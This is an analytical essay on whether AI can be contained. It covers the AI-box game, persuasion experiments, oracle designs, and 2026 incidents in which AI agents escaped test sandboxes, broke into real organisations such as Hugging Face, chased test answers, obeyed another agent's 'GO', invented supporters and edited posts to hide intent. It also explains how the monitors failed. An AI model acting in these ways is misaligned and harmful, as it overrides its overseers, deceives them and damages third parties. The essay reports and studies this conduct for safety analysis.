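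Self-modification is a harder case. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself. He accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. His objection to Melo's approach is that the next version will be a different system. He adds that a second AGI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

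If the keepers control the machine, they can answer both points by refusing to run a new version until it comes with a proof that it keeps the required property. A short program can check the proof, so the chain of supervisors can end with that program. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The AI could make only the improvements it could prove safe, and a rival without that rule might advance faster.

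Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go furthest, arguing in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) that undecidability makes perfect alignment and full control unattainable. They propose a population of AI agents with different aims that would keep one another in check. In their experiment, chatbots held ten debates on ethical questions while some participants tried to change the others' minds. Open models shifted their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The researchers interpret this as useful diversity, but it could equally mean that the open models are easy to manipulate. The debates also provide little evidence about whether one AI could physically restrain another.

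### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-wrote the containment papers with Babcock, applies these results most broadly. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that anything less is not enough when human survival is at stake.

He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would do them good. As the machine makes more decisions, people are better protected from their own bad orders but have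 less say. He concludes that no point on this scale guarantees both safety and control.

He also offers a paradox against explicit control. If someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!", it can neither obey nor disobey without breaking the order. This shows that no machine can follow every conceivable order, but only because some orders contradict themselves. Keepers who want to switch an AI off don't need it to follow such orders.

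Yampolskiy draws on impossibility results from a dozen fields, including Rice's theorem and the work of Alfonseca and colleagues. He notes that their proof holds only for arbitrary programs, and he agrees that in theory developers can design a particular AI to be safe, but he thinks that in practice they probably won't. A leading AI conference drew about 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might draw 100. He estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. That leaves about a 91% chance that people will have to deal with what he calls an arbitrary AI.

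Workshop attendance is a crude guide to who will build AGI, but the larger problem is that Rice's theorem and Yampolskiy's estimate use "arbitrary" in different senses. In the theorem, it means that a single test must work for every possible program, whereas Yampolskiy uses it for an AI whose builders didn't give safety much thought. Such an AI is still one particular program, and Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is hopelessly difficult to check, though it may be.

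Yampolskiy's later argument depends less on computability. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down public arguments about AI risk into their premises, reconstructs it from a podcast interview. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system keeps changing and people try to misuse it, with no second attempt after an existential failure. The comparison overstates the case, because no known law rules out a century without a fatal bug in the way that the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. But even a tiny yearly risk adds up over a century, as the small risk per question did in Turchin's example.

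The same reasoning applies to alignment. Whether an AI will always act on good motives is also a question about what a program will do, so Rice's theorem rules out a general test for it. Yampolskiy accepts this and is pessimistic about both alignment and containment. Anyone who rejects containment because no perfect test for harm exists would need to explain how they would recognise a well-motivated AI before relying on one.

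## Would the people in charge keep it locked in?

The second of the five claims is that an AI could escape even a sound enclosure by manipulating its gatekeeper. People often reply that the gatekeeper can just say no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, heard that reply so often that he turned it into a game in 2002.

### The AI-box experiment

One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The AI wins if the gatekeeper decides to let it out. Tricking the gatekeeper into accidentally typing the words that release it doesn't count. The AI player may lie and manipulate but may not offer bribes outside the game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may otherwise resist by any means, including being unreasonable or dropping out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless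 both agree.

The rules handicap both players. A real AI might get out by handing over plans for a machine that secretly serves its purposes, but that doesn't count as a win in the game. A real gatekeeper could consult colleagues or take time to decide. In the game, the gatekeeper decides alone, and if they ask for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky reports that he won three of his five games as the AI. He won the first two in 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20. His second opponent had said beforehand that he couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to get out. People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started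 to lose.

Later players have mostly done worse. A LessWrong member called Tuxedage played the AI four times, winning once and losing three times. Tuxedage reports the win in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, along with a game won as gatekeeper, and calls victories by the AI the exception. Two of the defeats came later in 2013. Before the first, the gatekeeper, Alexei, put his chance of losing at 2%, while Tuxedage was 90% confident of winning (*AI Box Experiment Update #3*). Alexei won, helped by a rule change that let him decide the facts of the imaginary world, but he came away thinking that Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% of the time. The other gatekeeper, who had put the risk of losing below 1%, held out for five hours but reported coming close to giving in.

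A more recent gatekeeper, the pseudonymous datawitch, describes losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch had told the other player, a housemate, that losing was impossible. No money was at stake, and the game ran well past two hours before datawitch typed the words that released the AI.

### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky called the results strictly anecdotal. If his five games were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning would run from about 15% to 95%. They weren't random, since players on both sides volunteered, and people are more likely to write up surprising results. Two commenters on datawitch's post mention winning easily as gatekeepers, and one suspects that such games often go unreported.

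The secrecy is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private because he thought critics who read one would say they'd have answered differently, which is probably true. But without transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to a good argument, wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or just got tired. People who read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, which rules out bribery but little else. Datawitch also defends secrecy, arguing that both players would have written different things if they had expected an audience.

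The stakes were also lower than they would be with a real AGI, since every gatekeeper knew that the "AI" was a person and that nobody would die if it got out. One sceptical commenter offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could talk him out of his money. Another pointed out that prisoners have every reason to talk their guards into releasing them, but almost never manage it.

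On the other hand, the AI in these games was played by a human, who had a few hours, in most cases no special knowledge of the gatekeeper, and rules that blocked the easier ways out. Some gatekeepers who had resolved in advance to say no still said yes. One honest game of that kind is enough to refute the claim that a forewarned and intelligent adult will always hold out. The games also count against the common reasoning that if people can't think of an argument that would move them, none exists. Alexei said afterwards that this had been a terrible way to estimate his own risk. The games don't show whether a real gatekeeper would give in often or rarely.

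### What large experiments have measured

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on a far larger scale, though on ordinary people's opinions and small choices rather than on guards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had assigned, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive of the standard models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

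In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant made it only slightly more persuasive, adding less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the models had only a participant's opinions and a few demographic details to work with. A contained AI that talked with the same engineers every day for a year would know them far better.

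Persuasion also doesn't require the most capable model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose from at least a dozen candidates at each turn. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have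 said in their place, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual debater or lay persuader who did better than the AI's average.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it match the debaters' pace, writing replies of about 50 words and waiting around a minute and a half before sending each one. It then tied with the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed. Participants could barely tell whether the claims were true.

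This helps gatekeepers, because a speed limit is easy to enforce. But the limit only brought the AI down to the level of coached champions, and Yudkowsky won his games at human typing speed. A system that was better at choosing arguments might also need fewer of them.

### From opinions to actions

Changing what people say on a survey is easier than changing what they do, so the experiments on behaviour matter more here. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 people who talked with an AI about one of eight real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

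The conversations also increased donations. In the last of the four experiments with human persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The petition study also found that the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Persuasion changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed, but it prompted action mainly among people who were already sympathetic. If the same pattern holds for gatekeepers, a colleague who already half believes the AI is safe and has a deadline to meet is a greater worry than a convinced opponent of release.

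*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) comes closer to the case of an AI with a hidden purpose. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a covert goal, such as steering someone towards a risky investment fund. A comparison group read information cards that argued for one side. The model was most effective on financial choices and least effective on health, where the cards sometimes worked better.

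Some participants talked to a version of the model that was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a version that had the covert goal but no such instructions. In the policy discussions, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. But for most outcomes, the more manipulative version was no more successful, so a filter that catches manipulative language might miss a lot of effective persuasion. Success in one field also did not predict success in another, so the results are weak evidence about security decisions, which the study did not test.

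### A guarded decision

All these participants should have been easier to persuade than a gatekeeper, because they had no duty to refuse, no training and no colleagues to answer to, and they risked only a signature or a pound. In the studies with human persuaders, they also weren't told whether they were talking to a machine. Someone whose support for release rises 12 points from 3 out of 100 is only at 15, and would still refuse. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

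However, an AI that wants to get out needs a gatekeeper to agree only once, so it hardly matters whether the gatekeeper regrets it later. An average shift also hides the people whose views changed a lot. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. Political opinions are easier to change than someone's commitment to a security rule, but a laboratory would have many gatekeepers and the AI could talk with them for months. If any one of them can let it out, containment depends on the most persuadable gatekeeper refusing even on their worst day.

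Keepers can guard against persuasion by requiring several people to agree to a release, keeping the AI's messages short and slow, and giving the decision to people who never talk with it. The AI-box rules excluded most of these precautions, and the persuasion experiments tested only the short, slow messages. Together, the precautions would make it much harder for the AI to win its release by asking directly. They would protect less against a colleague who passes on the AI's arguments in good faith, and not at all against the AI's influence through work that people asked it to do.

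### Why a leakproof AI would be useless

That influence is the second human weakness. It would remain even if the people guarding the AI never wavered, because people build an AI to use it.

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined how to isolate an AI perfectly. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he proposed creating the AI inside a simulated world, letting nothing in from outside, giving it no clue that another world existed, and then proceeding slowly. The keepers could watch the AI, but it must not be able to observe their reactions, because it could learn from those reactions how to manipulate its audience.

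Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that a completely leakproof system would be pointless, because an AI can benefit people only by affecting them. Information escapes as soon as people observe the AI. If they watch simulated scientists discover a new drug and then manufacture it themselves, the AI has changed the real world without leaving the simulation. If it worked out that someone was watching, it could choose which discoveries to make.

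The same reasoning applies to an AI that may answer only yes or no. Twenty answers can form 2^20 = 1,048,576 different messages, which is too few to carry an argument. But a company might use the answers to direct a research programme, asking which of two materials to test, then which of two methods to use, and so on. After twenty questions, the AI would have chosen one course of action from about a million.

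Suppose one of those million courses ends in disaster and nobody at the company can recognise it beforehand. If the company decided by flipping coins, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of taking that course. A hostile AI that foresaw the consequences could steer the company into disaster every time. It wouldn't need to be persuasive, because the company has already decided to follow its answers.

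The danger is limited because the AI can only choose among things its questioners are prepared to do. If they would refuse every harmful option, twenty answers can't hurt them. They can also take small steps and check the results before asking the next question. An answer they would have acted on anyway is safe too, but it adds nothing. The company pays for the AI's advice because it can't tell the good options from the bad ones itself.

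*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes an extreme form of isolation. An AI arrives in a message from an alien civilisation, and people run it on a computer on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. They still have to talk to it, or there would be no reason to run it. If it offers a cure for cancer in the form of plans for microscopic robots that nobody understands, they have to decide whether to build them. The paper also notes that the staff go home after work and have their own feelings about keeping a mind in prison. It relies on earlier work about boxed AI for its claim that an AI would talk its way out, so it illustrates that argument more than it confirms it.

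### Oracle AI

An oracle is an AI whose only job is to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the most careful study of the idea. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which draws on their longer paper, argues that oracles are strictly safer than AIs that act freely but still not particularly safe. It describes three ways an oracle could do harm from inside its box: by winning over a keeper, by supplying brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or by becoming so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

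One reason to use an oracle anyway is that a good box forces the AI to work through people, since it can't build anything itself. Simple barriers are best for this because a superintelligence might defeat a sophisticated electronic lock, but it can't knock down a wall without limbs.

A safe oracle should also be much easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians and communists would want an autonomous AI to do very different things, so each group would have to give it most of their own values. Both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. But accurate answers can still be harmful, so someone has to decide which questions people may ask, and the two groups would disagree about that too.

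The oracle paper adds several checks. Besides resetting the system after every run, keepers can allow only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which slows any attempt at manipulation. The third option lets the oracle convey more, since twenty answers can then select among about 3.5 billion courses of action. Keepers can also put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie works only if all of them tell the same one. This depends on the oracles being truly different, and systems that learned from much the same text might well agree on a convenient falsehood.

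Another check is to ask only questions that people could eventually solve themselves, and to verify a random sample of the oracle's answers. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. That is excellent for an honest but fallible oracle, but a hostile one might lie only once, on the question where it mattered most. A random check of 1,000 answers out of 100,000 would have only a 1% chance of including that lie. Restricting the oracle to questions people could eventually solve also gives up the answers they most want from a superintelligence, although getting checkable answers years sooner would still be very valuable.

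The claim that oracles are strictly safer holds if everything else stays the same, because the same AI can do less harm when it has fewer ways to act. But if the box makes people confident enough to build a more powerful system, or to follow the AI's advice with less scrutiny, they could lose some or all of the added safety.

### The systems people actually use

Commercial developers have mostly chosen usefulness over containment. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and leading models now work as agents that browse the web, write and run programs, and operate other software for users. Customers pay for this access, so a developer that cut it off to contain its model would risk losing business to competitors. With so many people relying on these systems, an AI might become too important to switch off even if it isn't superintelligent.

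There are still some gatekeepers: employees who read what a new model wrote in tests and decide whether to release it to the public. One commenter on datawitch's post thinks many people in the leading laboratories overestimate their ability to resist being persuaded to approve a model they shouldn't. A hostile model could seek approval just by being helpful and giving reassuring answers to employees who are looking forward to the launch, without pleading to be released.

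## What happened when developers tried to contain real systems in 2026?

Commercial developers still try to contain a model while they test it before release. Containment matters most in tests of hacking skill, because developers usually switch off the safeguards against misuse to see what the model can do, then tell it to break into a practice target. In 2026, several leading companies failed to keep such tests separate from the outside world.

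### An escape that Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, describes a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model ran in a sandbox meant to reach only a few approved online services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and message the researcher in charge. It got past the network restrictions onto the open internet, and the researcher found out by getting an email "while eating a sandwich in a park", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

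The model also posted details of its escape on several obscure websites without being asked. Because it had been told to escape, the escape is evidence of its capabilities, and we can infer much about its inclinations only from the posting. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic decided the model was too capable for general release and offered it only through Project Glasswing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

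In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test without being asked to and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated", ITPro reports. The agents worked on virtual computers, and OpenAI intended most of them to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied it and had its own internet connection. The agents found flaws in the service that its makers didn't know about.

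OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training used the service to leave a note for other agents. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed both events around that time, but the people who later led the security response didn't understand their significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. On-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

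OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic crashed it. Engineers fixed the flaws they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw.

Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own programs on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face noticed first. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which it dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system and reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Hugging Face did not then know whose system it was. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

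OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access and nearly eight weeks after they first had it. The same day, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff connected the two companies' problems on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alarm, but shutting down the whole family of models took longer. It reported the shutdown complete on 23 July, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

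The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the notes they left one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the secret text that counted as a correct answer, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the days they spent attacking another company did not raise their scores.

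Some agents refused to take part, including one that reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. Another agent recognised that it had no permission to attack real systems and paused, but continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

OpenAI removed the software service from that research environment, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one on 27 June might have ended the test two weeks before the break-in.

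### Connections left open at outside testers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

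Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had left the connection open, so the models had no barrier to defeat.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

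In July, Anthropic called all this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop seems to have been partly luck, since it kept attacking in most replays. Anthropic now thinks the models were biased towards whatever conclusion let them finish the task, and were reckless about the harm.

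The first search had also missed a case from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it added more layers. Testers now have to confirm that a sandbox is sealed before each test begins, and software watches for escape attempts, blocks them and ends the run. Prompts tell the model that it should not use the internet, rather than that it cannot.

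Meta had a similar failure with the same supplier. According to Fortune (2026), Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another organisation's systems after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration". Two days later the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's containment, its ability to detect such behaviour and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. When rival laboratories share a tester, the tester's mistakes can expose all of them.

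A milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The security firm Frontier Security tested it in an environment built with software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The settings allowed some outgoing connections, including to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model used them to get information from outside the test. It did not hack anyone, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. Frontier Security called the connection a leak in the sandbox, while AISI held users of its software responsible (eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*).

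### The UK institute's own test

AISI had its own incident that July. The institute wanted to know what models could do with the resources of a human attacker, so it deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It kept the agents separate from its other systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) finds that this barrier held and that no agent tried to break it.

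AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. When someone challenged the model in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The institute found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

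The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI stopped the activity much faster than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but three days is still a long time for an agent that works around the clock. AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens.

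In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. This can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in runs where they had everything they needed.

### OpenAI's second escape

On 18 August OpenAI announced improvements to its sandboxes and monitoring. On 20 September an agent got out again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent was working on an information-search task and did not have permission to use the internet. It found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a routine network service that the sandbox still allowed. OpenAI called this "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

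The known harm was slight, but OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in under three months and stopped running its most capable ones until it had strengthened its systems. It published its account on 25 September, five days after the escape. More may have happened on the weekend of the escape, since the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange.

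The repeat matters because OpenAI already had strong reasons to get containment right. It had been publicly embarrassed, paused training for two weeks, brought in outside security experts and used its own models to look for weaknesses. But repairing known escape routes still leaves defenders exposed to unknown ones. In July, agents had found a new way out the day after testing resumed, although engineers had closed the old one. In September, the way out was again a service that the sandbox needed for ordinary work.

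The September agent was also doing a search task, so an instruction to hack something cannot explain its behaviour. However, a month is a short time to rebuild a research network, and OpenAI had said in August that some of its systems still needed upgrades. A similar escape after a year of work would be much more worrying.

### Capable models or careless engineering?

Some people see these incidents as proof that nobody can contain a capable model. US lawmakers have cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI can evade human control, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI was more guarded, calling the breach a "warning shot" and saying that agents can now get around technical controls if developers lack proper safeguards.

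The July escape and the test of Mythos Preview best support this view, because in both the models defeated barriers that were working as their builders intended. The other cases are much weaker evidence about the strength of barriers, because Irregular had left a connection open by mistake and AISI had opened one on purpose.

Critics fault the companies' engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, says that a sandbox with a network service is not an air gap. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising", because the institute had allowed internet access and removed the filters (Willison). They are right that these enclosures were weak. Every incident involved a computer with a network connection, so none of them shows that an AI can cross an air gap.

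But poor engineering and capable models can both help explain the incidents. AISI says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. Allowing that access became careless because the models had changed. The weak points also existed for a reason, since OpenAI's agents needed software to do their work and AISI's needed to download tools. An air gap would have prevented both incidents, but it would also have made the tests harder to run or less realistic.

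Others emphasize that the systems were trying to do well on a test. Researchers use the term reward hacking for a model finding an unintended way to earn the reward in its training or test. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software.

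Both results suggest that developers can make escapes much rarer without strengthening containment. They are less reassuring about what happens when a system tests its containment, because the argument about containment never assumed that the AI was malicious. OpenAI's agents behaved much like the game-playing AI that Babcock and colleagues imagined, which breaks out while pursuing a high score. Some of them also stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group later. That resembles the drive for resources that Bostrom predicted, though these agents sought resources only for an exam.

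None of these systems was superintelligent, and none was committed to working against the people running it. Most did little to hide. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on a company server, wrote out their reasoning where staff could have read it, and generated so much traffic that they crashed the service they depended on. Mythos 5 did disguise its earlier posts in AISI's test, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases from its own evaluations. The two companies still took weeks or months to understand what was happening, and a hostile AI that valued secrecy would presumably be harder to catch.

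The companies were also not using their best defences. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors knowing what had happened. When Anthropic ran a similar check on its own cases, monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event missed the case involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat this as true. Anthropic's separate system for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

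The incidents are good evidence of how real organisations contain AI under commercial pressure, but weak evidence of how well the best possible containment would work. The first may matter more to the argument that containment fails, because a superintelligence would be in the hands of organisations like these. They allowed a test to continue after an alarm, trusted a supplier's settings without checking them and in one case heard about a break-in from the victim.

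### What companies would have to disclose

The Hugging Face breach became public because Hugging Face detected it and published what it knew. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability and disclosure standards. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was among those who pressed OpenAI for "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its full technical report a month later.

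The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would not have closed the gap. The bill names the breach as an example of the danger, and it would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. But developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when these happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking such a test. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public, so its drafters could not have had the case in mind when they wrote the exemption.

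No firm rule sets when companies must disclose such incidents, so they decide for themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI waited weeks to disclose that one of its models had taken over a page on a German wiki as a message board for agents, and that the company is now drafting its own framework for such disclosures. Kahn reports that by late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the US and Australia. An expert quoted by Scientific American suspects that other companies have been less forthcoming than OpenAI.

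A rule requiring developers to report incidents would also need to require them to search their records, since a developer that never searches would have nothing to report. Anthropic had the records of its January break-in but found it only after another company's scandal prompted a search.

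## If one developer contains its AI, is anyone else safer?

Suppose one company fixed every weakness that came to light in 2026 and contained its AI perfectly. Its rivals could still build their own AIs and lose control of them. This is the third of the five claims, and it could be true even if the first two were false.

### The deck of cards

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered a world where one hostile AI can destroy humanity despite everything that people and friendly AIs do to stop it, and where no AI can keep people from building the next one. He compared each attempt to build a powerful AI to dealing a card from a deck in which the ace of clubs is a superintelligence that destroys humanity. Anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up that card. People could survive in such a world only if every developer succeeded every time, which Yudkowsky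 considered impossible.

But he also thought such a world was unlikely. His deck also has an ace of hearts, a friendly superintelligence, and he thought the first superintelligence, friendly or hostile, would probably be strong enough to decide the outcome. The result then depends on which ace comes up first. If each attempt is twice as likely to produce a hostile superintelligence as a friendly one, the hostile one comes first two times in three. That is true whether people deal one card a year or one a day, so slowing down helps only if they use the time to improve the odds.

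Some people hope to stay safe by building only AIs that stay below a fixed level of capability. Yudkowsky replied that unless these weak AIs can defeat stronger ones, or prevent people from building them, they make no difference, and people will go on building stronger ones. Much the same is true of a powerful AI whose keepers let it do nothing outside its box. It hurts nobody, but it doesn't stop anyone else's AI from hurting people.

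The number of developers also matters. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky considered a future with so much computing power that a project could get ahead by neglecting safety. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". If each project has an independent 95% chance of being careful, the chance that all of them are careful is about 60% with ten projects and about 0.6% with a hundred.

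### Ten developers over ten years

If each of ten developers has a 2% chance per year of fatally losing control of its AI, the chance that all ten get through a year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of disaster. Getting through ten years takes a hundred successes, one per developer per year. The chance of that is 0.98 to the hundredth power, or about 13%, so the chance of disaster over the decade is about 87%.

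Suppose one of the ten developers contains its AI perfectly. The other nine still produce an 84% chance of disaster. If all ten had instead cut their yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the total would have fallen to 63%, so a modest improvement by every developer helps far more than perfect containment by one. Nine perfect developers also can't make up for a reckless one, because a single developer with a yearly risk of 20% produces an 89% chance of disaster by itself.

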